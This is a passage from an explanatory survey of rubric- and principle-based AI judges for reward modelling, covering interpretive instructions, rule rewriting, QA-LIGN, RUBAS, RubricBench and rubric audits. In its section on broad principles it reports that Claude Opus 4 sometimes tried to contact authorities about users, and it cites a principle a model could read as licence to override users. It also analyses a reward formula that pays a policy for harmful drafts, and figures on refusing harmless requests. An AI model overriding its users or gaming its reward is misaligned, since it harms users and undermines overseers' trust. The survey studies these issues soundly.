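One remedy is to keep the rule as written and give the judges instructions for interpreting it. He et al. wrote 12 such instructions, adapted from *Reading Law*, a legal handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under the narrow instruction, judges keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the broad one they consider the rule's purpose. Other instructions are more technical, such as one to treat a list as complete, so that the rule doesn't cover anything missing from it.

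The researchers tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy among the five judges.

| Rule, shortened | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
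| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but a few slightly increased it, and no single instruction was best for every rule. Even the best instruction for each rule removed only about a quarter to a third of the entropy, and that figure overstates the benefit because the best instruction was chosen after the results were known.

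Agreement between judges is a poor guide to correctness, as the narrow and broad columns show. For the rule about assumptions, both instructions reduced disagreement, even though they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. A developer who wanted only consistent judges could choose either, but choosing the right one requires knowing what the rule's authors meant.

### Rewriting a rule until its readings agree

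The other remedy changes the rule's wording. To simulate 12 interpreters, He and colleagues gave one judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, each of the 12 interpretive instructions in turn. A smaller model rewrote the rule, and the researchers favoured rewrites on which the simulated interpreters agreed.

They tried this in two ways. In the first, they prompted the small model for ten rewrites per round, kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated this until further rounds brought little improvement. In the second, they trained the small model with GRPO, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original text. Seven people then compared each rewrite with its original and gave it 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly and 0 if they were unsure.

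For each rule, the researchers highlighted one low-entropy rewrite from among those that most annotators accepted. All five highlighted rewrites came from a model trained on the five rules together.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
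| "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| "respect" freedom of thought and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

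Disagreement almost vanished, but the first rewrite shows what that can cost. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it fails the original rule on a literal reading. It passes the rewritten rule on almost any reading, because it doesn't promote torture either. The interpreters agree more because the rule now requires less. (The discussion in the paper describes this change the wrong way round, but its lists of rules give the wording above.)

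The difference would matter if a user asked for a summary of a dictator's arguments for torture. The original rule seems to require some opposition to torture, while a neutral summary could satisfy the new one. Anthropic's authors may well have preferred the weaker version, since few people want a chatbot that denounces torture in unrelated answers, but the fall in entropy can't show whether they did.

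#### The penalty on rewriting

To discourage large changes, the reward in the GRPO version included a penalty based on edit distance, which measures how many characters differ between the two texts:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. He and colleagues report that the penalty kept rewrites closer to the original wording, though by different amounts for different rules. The penalty is still a weak safeguard. When training on a single rule, the researchers used conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which for 12 interpreters means a split of 8 to 4 or closer. Removing all that disagreement would add at least 0.72 to the reward, while changing every character would subtract at most 0.2. The model would therefore get a higher reward by replacing the whole rule if the new one produced agreement.

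The penalty also depends on how many characters change, regardless of meaning. Adding "not" to a rule can reverse it while changing only a few characters, and a faithful paraphrase may change most of them.

Even so, the trained models preserved meaning better than the prompted one, although the prompted model was explicitly told to maintain the rule's core intent. Only one of its five rewrites passed the annotators' check. The worst turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that teaches positive behaviour, which interpreters could presumably agree on easily.

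The annotators compared one text with another, but nobody asked the people who wrote Anthropic's principles whether the new rules matched their intent. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee this. For the torture rule, the annotators unanimously accepted a different rewrite, which required an answer to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" such practices, while the highlighted version was rated only 0.43.

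The simulated interpreters were also a poor stand-in for different judges. The five real judges disagreed most about the equality rule, but it was among the five rules that the simulated interpreters disagreed about least. The torture rule caused a lot of disagreement in the simulation and relatively little among the real judges. The researchers didn't try the rewritten rules on the five judges, so the near-zero entropies show only that one model's verdicts had become less sensitive to how it was told to read the rule.

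### From written guidelines to propositions

OpenAI's researchers had already tried a more direct way to reduce the judge's discretion. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) argued that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harm. Human annotators had filled similar gaps with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

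The method starts from detailed guidelines that the relevant people have already agreed on. One guideline defines which requests are unsafe, and another sets out whether the model should refuse briefly, refuse more sympathetically or comply with each kind of request. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

The researchers split these behaviours into propositions, yes/no statements such as "Response contains a short apology." They then wrote rules that rank combinations of propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable. Saying that the model can't help counts in an answer's favour when the model should refuse and against it when the model should comply. A bare principle leaves the judge to decide when it applies, and classifying the request first settles much of that question.

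For each answer, the judge estimates the probability that each proposition is true. A simple formula weights these probabilities and those of the three rankings, then adds the result to an ordinary reward model's helpfulness score. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial answers whose correct ranking they knew. They applied the rules directly during reinforcement learning because training a preference model on them first, as in Constitutional AI, could lose some of the rules' detail.

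Mu and colleagues also checked the judge's reading of the propositions. They labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the judge's prompts so that its verdicts better matched their labels. The largest judge got 93.6% of its verdicts right, compared with 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% for successively smaller ones. Clear items evidently help little when the judge is too weak to apply them. The 93.6% is probably too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same answers they had used to adjust the prompts.

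The trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained with human feedback on safety and 95.8 for a baseline trained for helpfulness. Its main advantage over the human-feedback model was that it refused far fewer harmless requests while remaining about as safe. The people who wrote the propositions also labelled the examples, so the labels probably reflected the intended reading. But the method depends on existing guidelines, and Mu and colleagues treat writing them as a separate problem.

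### From three values to 167 questions

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) started with the three values of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini drafted questions for each, and the researchers lightly edited them and removed duplicates. The final list had 167 questions covering 40 aspects of behaviour and stayed fixed throughout training. One honesty question is whether the assistant clearly indicates when it is unsure.

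The language models therefore did most of the interpreting. The researchers chose honesty as a value, but a model proposed what an honest answer should contain. The judge also decided which questions were relevant to an answer and could skip the rest, so that a limerick would not fail a question about medical caution.

Of the 167 questions, 42 are yes/no gates, and the rest receive grades from A to F. An answer that fails any gate for an aspect scores −1 on that aspect. Otherwise, it gets the value of its lowest grade there, from 1 for an A to −1 for an F. Dineen and colleagues average these scores within each value and compute:

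score = the lower of (harmlessness) and (the average of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness)

An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.3 for harmlessness would average 0.5 but receive a reward of −0.3, the lowest of the three scores. The researchers say a single safety violation therefore caps the reward. However, the harmlessness score is itself an average. If it covered ten aspects and an answer failed one gate but earned top marks on the other nine, its harmlessness score would still be 0.8.

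Another part of the formula rewards the policy for writing a bad draft and then fixing it. The policy writes a draft, receives a critique based on the judge's answers and then writes a revision. Its reward is the sum of the two scores, plus ten times any improvement. A perfect draft followed by a perfect revision earns 1 + 1 = 2, while the worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision earns −1 + 1 + 10 × 2 = 20. The researchers found that harmful drafts persisted after training and expected a longer run to reduce them, but the formula rewards the policy for continuing to write them, and would do so even if all 167 questions matched what the researchers meant by their three values.

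The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had modified to comply with harmful requests. For comparison, they trained the same model using DPO, with answers from a safety-trained Llama preferred over answers from the modified model. Only the final revision counted in the safety tests, so harmful drafts did not affect the results.

| Training | Unsafe answers, six general tests | Unsafe answers, stronger attacks | Harmless requests refused |
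|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.67% |

The low refusal rate is the most impressive result, although it comes from only 200 prompts. QA-LIGN did much better on safety than DPO with the same number of steps, and about as well on the general tests as the longer DPO run. Each QA-LIGN step took far more computation, because asking 167 questions about five answers to each of 16 prompts requires 13,360 judgments.

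The experiment doesn't show whether splitting the values into questions caused the improvement, because it didn't include training with a judge that applies the three values without splitting them. The DPO baseline used the same harmful prompts but learned from fixed pairs of answers, without a judge. The QA-LIGN judge was an unmodified copy of the small starting model. Dineen and colleagues chose it because safety-trained models often refuse to grade harmful material, but the accuracy figures from OpenAI's smaller judges suggest a risk of many wrong verdicts.

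### From safety goals to checks in code

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, June 2026) applied the idea to agents and went back to writing separate items for each task. Its rubrics cover which tools an agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe and whether that response is helpful. GPT-5.1 wrote the training tasks and then a rubric for each, using templates such as a requirement to call a particular tool.

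A program checks every kind of item except whether the agent refused. A separate model decides that because refusals take too many forms for a program to recognise reliably. For a payment task, caution can become a maximum amount that a program compares with the amount the agent entered. This removes the risk of a judge misreading the item, but GPT-5.1 still has to decide which tools are dangerous and what the maximum should be.

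Loye and colleagues checked those decisions on 200 tasks. People revised GPT-5.1's rubrics to fix items that were ambiguous, too permissive, illogical or inconsistent with the task's tools. Scores from the original and revised rubrics differed by 0.115 on average, on a scale that runs mainly from −1 to 1. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, scores from the different versions differed by about as much, 0.120 on average.

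The researchers take these figures as support for using GPT-5.1's rubrics in training. Variation between repeated versions is largely noise, but the human revisions were generally stricter, which is more concerning because it looks more like drift. GPT-5.1's rubrics were closer to the human versions than two other models' rubrics were, but this comparison favours GPT-5.1 because the human reviewers started from its text.

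Training with GRPO on 2,353 tasks reduced risk substantially in some models. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.5. A simpler reward, based only on whether the agent refused and which tools it used, reduced risk to 24.2%. The difference between the two rewards was much smaller for Qwen3-14B, whose risk was 24.8%, compared with 26.4% under the simpler reward. For GLM-4.7-Flash, risk fell from 37.1% to 28.2%, and the simpler reward left it unable to use tools.

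The researchers also removed one area of the rubric at a time. When they removed the items on tool inputs, the safety score rose by 6.2 points and the tool use score fell by 3.8. Those items seem to have helped the agent complete legitimate tasks, though a developer looking only at the safety score would conclude that they did harm.

An agent can behave as intended for the wrong reason. In one example, a user asked an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. Most of the comparison models deleted two apps, one of them a banking app. The RUBAS model asked which apps to remove, and Loye and colleagues write that it detected the risk. But its printed reasoning never mentions risk. It asked because it wrongly concluded that it had no tool for finding the apps' sizes, when the search tool would have returned them. A check on the agent's actions would approve this behaviour, but the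 same agent might delete the banking app once it had the sizes.

### The case for leaving principles broad

People who prefer broad principles can point to examples like this one. A model that understood why it should be careful with other people's property would hesitate over a banking app even if no item mentioned one, while a model trained on a list of forbidden actions would have less reason to. Dineen and colleagues concede that harmful behaviour outside their 167 questions may go undetected and unpunished. Adding questions helps only with behaviours that somebody has already thought of.

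Legal drafters have long faced the same choice. He et al. note that legislators sometimes use open language on purpose, because it lets people who disagree about details support the same text and can be applied to circumstances nobody foresaw. They accept that ambiguity can be a reasonable compromise and that some decision-makers value it.

They reply that broad laws work only when institutions control how people interpret them. Courts follow precedent, higher courts correct lower ones, and legislative records help judges work out what a law was for. Constitutional AI has no equivalent to such institutions. They give the example of a principle favouring answers "less risky for humanity in the long run", which a model could take as permission to override individual users for the greater good. They also mention an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities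 about users it considered egregiously immoral, though they admit that such behaviour is hard to trace to a principle.

Mu and colleagues give a more practical reply: a company that releases a chatbot needs to control which requests the chatbot refuses and in what style, and a general appeal to harmlessness doesn't specify either. This is convincing where the company has already decided what it wants, such as a short apology with no moralising, but less so for situations it hasn't considered, which broad principles are supposed to cover.

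General principles and checklists can also work together. Government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and the statute remains the authority when a regulation produces a bad result. A developer could likewise use a principle to correct the checklist items derived from it. This requires someone who can say what the principle meant, and preferably a record of the cases it was written to address.

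Experiments could test whether broad principles generalise better, but these projects don't. The closest comparison is in *RUBAS*, where Loye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a single verdict of safe or unsafe from a safety model. Average risk fell to 26.0% with the single verdict and to 15.9% with the rubrics. But the safety model saw only the user's instruction and the agent's final response, while the rubric checks could also inspect the agent's use of tools. A fair test would give the same judge the same evidence, train one copy of a policy on the whole principle and another on the rubric items, and compare them on cases that the item writers had not anticipated. The people who wrote the principle would have to decide which answers were right in those cases.

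## Testing whether generated items match what was meant

A rubric can produce the wrong preference even when the judge grades every item correctly. In the blockchain example, answer A kept to the word limit but was full of jargon, and answer B was plain but 15 words too long. With all four items, B won by 0.77 to 0.67. If the rubric writer had left out the item on unexplained technical terms, the remaining weights would add up to 2.0, so A would score 2.0/2.0 = 1.00 and B would score 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. Training would then push the policy towards jargon, and checking the judge's verdicts would not reveal the problem.

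The missing item is easy to leave out because it is an implicit requirement. Noticing the omission takes a second account of what the instruction required, written independently of the rubric. Researchers have mostly asked people to write that account, then compared it with the generated rubric.

### The same judge with different items

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. The pairs came from existing collections and covered chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. The researchers kept only hard cases. In some, the instruction had several requirements, stated or implied. The paper's example of an implied requirement is that an explanation of blockchain for grandparents has to avoid jargon. In other cases, the worse answer looked better because it was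 at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. The rest contained faulty reasoning that a correct final answer could hide.

Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, kept only the items that had consensus, and removed any that were subjective or inessential. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items.

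Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it chose the answer people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
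| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most judges did about 27 points better with the human rubric than with their own. Stronger models had the same problem. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.1 points from writing a rubric, and it did worse with that rubric than GPT-4o-mini did with the human one.

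The judges might have been bad at applying the generated items, so the researchers also asked two people to grade 100 of the pairs. They chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% to 54%. Since the people's accuracy fell about as much as the model's, the generated items must be the main problem.

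Extra computation didn't help much either. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per instruction instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics over several rounds changed accuracy by about a point or less. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two items drawn at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. More sampling evidently produced more items of the same kind but not the missing ones.

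The 27-point gap probably overstates the problem for ordinary requests. The researchers chose many pairs because surface cues pointed to the wrong answer, which is why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. They also tested the rubrics only for judging and did not train a policy on them. A policy in training produces many pairs with obvious differences, which even a poor rubric can rank correctly. But it receives thousands of updates from the same kind of rubric, so a small, consistent omission could matter more in training than in a single comparison.

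### Counting missing and surplus items

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the lists directly, using two measures:

recall = human items that at least one generated item matches ÷ all human items

unmatched rate = generated items that match no human item ÷ all generated items

If the four-item blockchain rubric is the reference, a generated rubric might replace its item on technical terms with one that asks for an analogy. Recall would then be 3/4 and the unmatched rate 1/4. Both figures are fairly good, even though the generated rubric is missing one of the reference's two essential items.

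The researchers evaluated five methods of generating rubrics, using a Qwen model to decide which items matched. Two items counted as a match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. People who checked 200 of the model's decisions agreed with 79% of them.

| Method | Items per rubric | Recall | Unmatched rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
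| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The researchers call the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh. If a generated rubric copied all five items of a human rubric and added ten sensible ones, 67% of its items would be unmatched, close to the figures for the longer rubrics in the table. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each item was to what the user wanted. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented items, to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human ones, so most of the unmatched items were at least loosely relevant.

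The recall figures are more troubling, because even CheckEval missed nearly half of the human items. The researchers suspect that it did best because it starts from general criteria that people had selected. The same analysis by Claude also suggests that strict items were more likely to matter when people wrote them (a correlation of 0.31 between strictness and necessity), while the generated items were often strict about things the user may not have cared about (0.13).

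Figures like these also depend heavily on how a match is defined. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared generated rubrics for medical questions with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. When a score of 0.1 was enough for a match, 8.7% of the generated items had no counterpart, and when the threshold was 0.2, 55.7% had none. A developer can use such a measure to compare two rubric writers under the same definition, but can learn little from a single percentage about how many items are wrong.

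### Requests that nobody should take literally

One instruction in *RubricBench* asked for Java code to convert any SQL database query into the format used by the database system MongoDB, and "to handle all the cases". No short program can do this. The human-written rubric required acknowledging this, stating which cases the code covered and implementing those. The generated rubric treated full coverage as mandatory and also required specific software libraries and a specific programming pattern that the user had not mentioned.

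One answer offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything, while the other explained the limits and proposed a version for some cases. The honest answer did better under the human rubric but worse under the generated one. The rubric writer had followed the words of the instruction closely, but it wrongly treated every request as possible, so it turned an unrealistic demand into a condition that only a misleading answer could appear to meet.

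A similar assumption affected the rubrics generated for unsafe requests. One user wanted a lurid description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a brief, respectful refusal, while the generated one required the details and had no item about refusing. On safety pairs, of which there were only about 80, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, writing a rubric nearly doubled accuracy on instruction following, from 32.3% to 62.9%, but slightly lowered it on safety, from 33.8% to 31.3%. Breaking a request into parts helps when the user's words specify a good response but can do harm when the right response is to decline.

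The human rubrics are open to dispute too. Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate and avoid calculating from a guess. The generated rubric accepted an answer that assumed 3%. The annotators had a reason, since an invented rate can mislead, but many users would probably welcome an example calculation with the assumption clearly stated.

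The annotators had not written these instructions, and no one asked the original users what they wanted. The human rubrics in this test therefore contain what trained readers agreed on, which approximates the intended reading well but can still be wrong. Merging also removed items the readers disagreed on, so the benchmark, like AdvancedIF, largely leaves out disputed requirements.

### When a rubric is worse than none

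In *RubricBench*, judges did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than without any. But in the Meta paper *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o did worse with its own rubrics. They tested it on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and on PPE, a collection of about 10,000 human preferences from a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

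| What GPT-4o used to judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive splitting, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive splitting, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's JudgeBench score by 12.7 points. The researchers attribute the drop to generic items that distract the judge or add noise. This is plausible for mathematics, where a rubric writer that hasn't solved the problem can ask for a correct solution but can't say what it is. The judge may then give too much weight to items it can easily check, such as whether the answer shows its steps. In *RubricBench*, judges without a rubric were misled by length and polish, so even a crude list could correct some of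 their mistakes.

#### Splitting items that too many answers pass

Shen and colleagues propose a remedy called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model first reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes an initial set of items. If more than two of the eight answers meet an item, it counts as too broad, and the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then removes duplicates and items that seem to favour worse answers. The cycle continues until the method has rejected 15 proposed items. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

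For the blockchain request, all eight answers might pass an item asking whether the explanation suits the grandparents. Splitting that item into separate ones on technical terms, everyday comparisons and sentence length could recover the missing requirement. But splitting can also go too far. If one sample answer compared a blockchain to a village notebook, the model might write an item that requires a notebook. The researchers recognise this danger and rely on duplicate removal and the limit on rejections to contain it.

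To explain when more items help, they derive an upper bound on the probability that the combined items favour the wrong answer. In the simplest case, there are m items with equal weights. Each has the same average tendency μ to favour the better answer and the same noise variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two items. The bound is then:

probability of a wrong preference ≤ exp(−m × μ² ÷ (2σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]))

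If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 5 items to 20 quadruples the exponent. If ρ is 0.5, the factor m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] grows only from 1.67 to 1.90, so the 15 extra items add little. The method therefore gives less weight to items whose verdicts are correlated. The bound also assumes that μ is positive for every item, which can fail if an item is based on a misreading and consistently favours the worse answer.

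The method tries to catch such items by comparing an answer from GPT-4o with one from Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. It discards any item on which the weaker model's answer scores higher. The researchers admit that this check can fail when people value caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or refusal, and they recommend disabling it there or checking against several strong models. If GPT-4o's explanation of blockchain ran to 170 words and Llama's to 120, the filter would discard the word limit, even though the user had stated it outright. *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, adapts the method to filter items using a ranking of 16 models, which should make the filter less sensitive to one weak model's quirks.

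#### How much the sample answers contribute

The choice of sample answers greatly affected GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench. It reached 73.3% with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini, 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, and 60.3% with samples from GPT-4o and the small Llama model. Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit of Gemini's answers to more diverse styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini could solve questions that GPT-4o couldn't, so its answers showed the rubric writer what a correct solution contained. In that case, some of the improvement came from new information, and splitting the writer's own ideas more finely would have helped much less.

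The researchers also trained two small models on WildChat prompts. On BiGGen Bench, which grades answers with items specific to each prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training with single-pass rubrics written from sample answers, and 82.8% after training with recursive rubrics. For Llama 3.1 8B, training with the single-pass rubrics lowered the safety score from 70.1% to 61.0%, while the score was 70.9% with the recursive rubrics. These results are better evidence than the paper's headline figure, which is a rise of up to 160% in the training reward.

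### Consistency within a model and help from experts

A developer without human rubrics might ask a model to write each rubric several times and keep the items that recur. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this. In its framework, GER-Eval, language models design their own evaluation criteria and then apply them. The paper reports that the models wrote clear criteria that suited the task and applied them reliably, but scored less reliably when the task required factual knowledge.

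Siro and colleagues conclude that evaluation by language models is "consistent within models but fragmented across them". Criteria from closed models such as GPT-4o carried over to other models better than those from open models such as Llama. If one model reliably writes an item about warmth for the grandparents and another writes one about vocabulary, rerunning either model won't reveal the disagreement. Comparing items from different model families is an easy way to find instructions that need a person's attention.

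Another option is to show the rubric writer what experts asked for in similar cases. For each medical question, Dhole and Agichtein retrieved the 20 most similar questions from a training set and gave Qwen3-14B the physicians' rubrics for them. At the stricter threshold, the share of physicians' items that the generated rubric missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the unmatched rate fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. When they scored physicians' answers with both the generated and the physicians' rubrics, the correlation between the scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with rubrics for random questions and 0.55 with rubrics for similar ones.

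The format of a physician's rubric therefore helped a little, and relevant medical content helped more. Training Qwen directly on physicians' rubrics made its wording resemble theirs but raised the correlation only to 0.46, so similar wording does not ensure similar scores.

One of their examples also contains a fault that comparing the wording would miss. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen's rubric without examples is supposed to add points for good behaviour and subtract them for bad behaviour, but it assigns −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and −4 to an item that says the answer does not downplay the urgency. A judge that follows these items literally would penalise an answer for being safe.

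Five of the ten items have this problem. An answer that did everything the rubric describes would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero, and playing down the urgency would raise its score by 4. Similar errors elsewhere may partly explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Retrieval raised the average to 0.408, but the rubric it produced for this question still has one item with the wrong sign. It also has overlapping items that reward advice to transfer the woman and penalise its absence, so the same requirement counts more than once.

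### Editing an answer to see what the items reward

The tests described so far compare wording or grade answers that already exist. For training, a developer needs to know whether an answer that improves on the generated rubric has also improved by the expert's standards. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, test this by editing answers. Their paper, from October 2026, uses 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, answered each question and then made the smallest changes needed for its answer to pass every item in a generated rubric. A judge then checked the original and edited answers against the physicians' rubric. The measure is:

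transfer = (expert items met after the edit − expert items met before) ÷ expert items failed before

If the rubric in the blockchain example omitted the item on technical terms, the model would need to cut at least 16 words from answer B to pass, and it might well cut the explanations of those terms. The answer would then meet the word limit but fail the omitted item. It would meet three of the original four items both before and after the edit, so the transfer would be (3 − 3) ÷ 1 = 0, even though its score on the flawed rubric would rise from 0.65 to 1.00.

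The medical answers showed a similar pattern. Editing them to pass Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics did not improve their results on the physicians' items. After edits to pass Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the answers passed 11% of the physicians' items they had previously failed, the only gain clearly above zero among the three rubric writers tested.

Edits that made answers worse had a much larger effect. When Skalnes and colleagues had the model edit its answers to fail every generated item, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' items they had previously met. When the model edited its answers to fail every physicians' item, they lost 40% to 65% of the generated ones. The generated rubrics were therefore much better at detecting a damaged answer than at showing how to improve a good one.

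A likely reason is that a strong model's answers already meet the obvious requirements, which both lists contain, so the requirements left unmet are specific to each list. When the researchers edited answers to pass one failed generated item at a time, the edits for 82% to 87% of those items changed no grades on the physicians' rubric. When they edited answers to fail generated items that the answers had passed, the edits changed no grades on that rubric in 47% to 57% of cases.

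The large losses are partly a result of the test's design, because an answer that has to fail every item may become so bad that it would fail almost any rubric. The design explains the small gains less easily, although a prompted edit differs from training, where a policy can learn from many prompts at once. The gap between losses and gains also appeared with most of the other models that supplied answers, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

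More familiar measures didn't show this difference. On the same questions, the three rubric writers had similar, middling scores for overlap with the physicians' items and for correlation with their scores. The overlap score ranged from about 0.5 down to 0.1, depending on how the prompt defined a match. Skalnes and colleagues also repeated a test from *RubricRAG* of whether a rubric gives a physician's answer a higher score than a deliberately bad one. The physicians' own rubrics did so only about 60% of the time, so the test is a poor standard for generated rubrics.

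### Why generated rubrics could still train well

These findings seem to contradict the result by Gunjal and colleagues, in which a policy trained on generated rubrics did slightly better than one trained on physicians' rubrics. The results differ mainly because the rubric writer in that study was given reference answers, while the writers in *RubricBench* and the editing test were given only the instruction.

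A reference answer gives the rubric writer relevant information that the instruction leaves out. For the bicarbonate question, it gave the dose. For the blockchain request, an explanation in everyday language would show the writer that vocabulary mattered. The samples from Gemini probably gave GPT-4o such information on JudgeBench, and the physicians' rubrics for similar questions gave it to Qwen. Rubric quality improved in each case when the writer had this information.

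This doesn't explain everything, because the generated rubrics without reference answers fell short of the physicians' by less than three points, far less than the gap in *RubricBench*. The strength of the policy may explain some of the rest. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small base model with many obvious faults that even an incomplete rubric could correct. The editing test started with answers from a much stronger model, and most of the generated items that those answers failed had no effect on the physicians' verdicts. If so, generated rubrics will help less as a policy improves. Training a weak and a strong policy on the same rubrics would test this.

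### Auditing a sample of generated rubrics

A small team can combine these tests into an audit before it spends money on training.

1. **Choose the sample.** Draw about 100 rubrics at random from the training set. If 20 have a serious fault, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and if none do, it is probably below about 3%. Add a separate batch of requests that are impossible, vague or unsafe, because a random sample may contain too few of them, and report the results for that batch separately.

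2. **Write down the intended reading first.** Ask the person who gave each instruction what an acceptable answer must do, before they see the generated items or any answers. If that person is unavailable, ask two people separately. Keep a record of where they disagree, since a merged list would make an ambiguous instruction look clear.

3. **Compare the lists by hand.** For every intended requirement, look for a generated item that would accept and reject the same answers. Report recall for essential requirements on their own, so that minor matches can't hide an omission like the one about technical terms. Then sort the unmatched items into reasonable additions, demands the user wouldn't care about and demands that conflict with the request.

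4. **Score an answer that should win.** Find or write one that the requester would gladly accept and work out its score under the generated rubric. If it doesn't come close to the maximum, look for reversed signs, duplicates and demands that nobody made. This check would have exposed the rubric for the woman in labour immediately.

5. **Damage and improve answers on purpose.** Take the good answer and break one intended requirement at a time. The score should fall each time. Adding jargon to a good explanation of blockchain would leave the flawed three-item rubric's score unchanged and so reveal the gap. Next, take a mediocre answer from the policy, edit it until it passes every generated item, and ask the requester whether it is now better.

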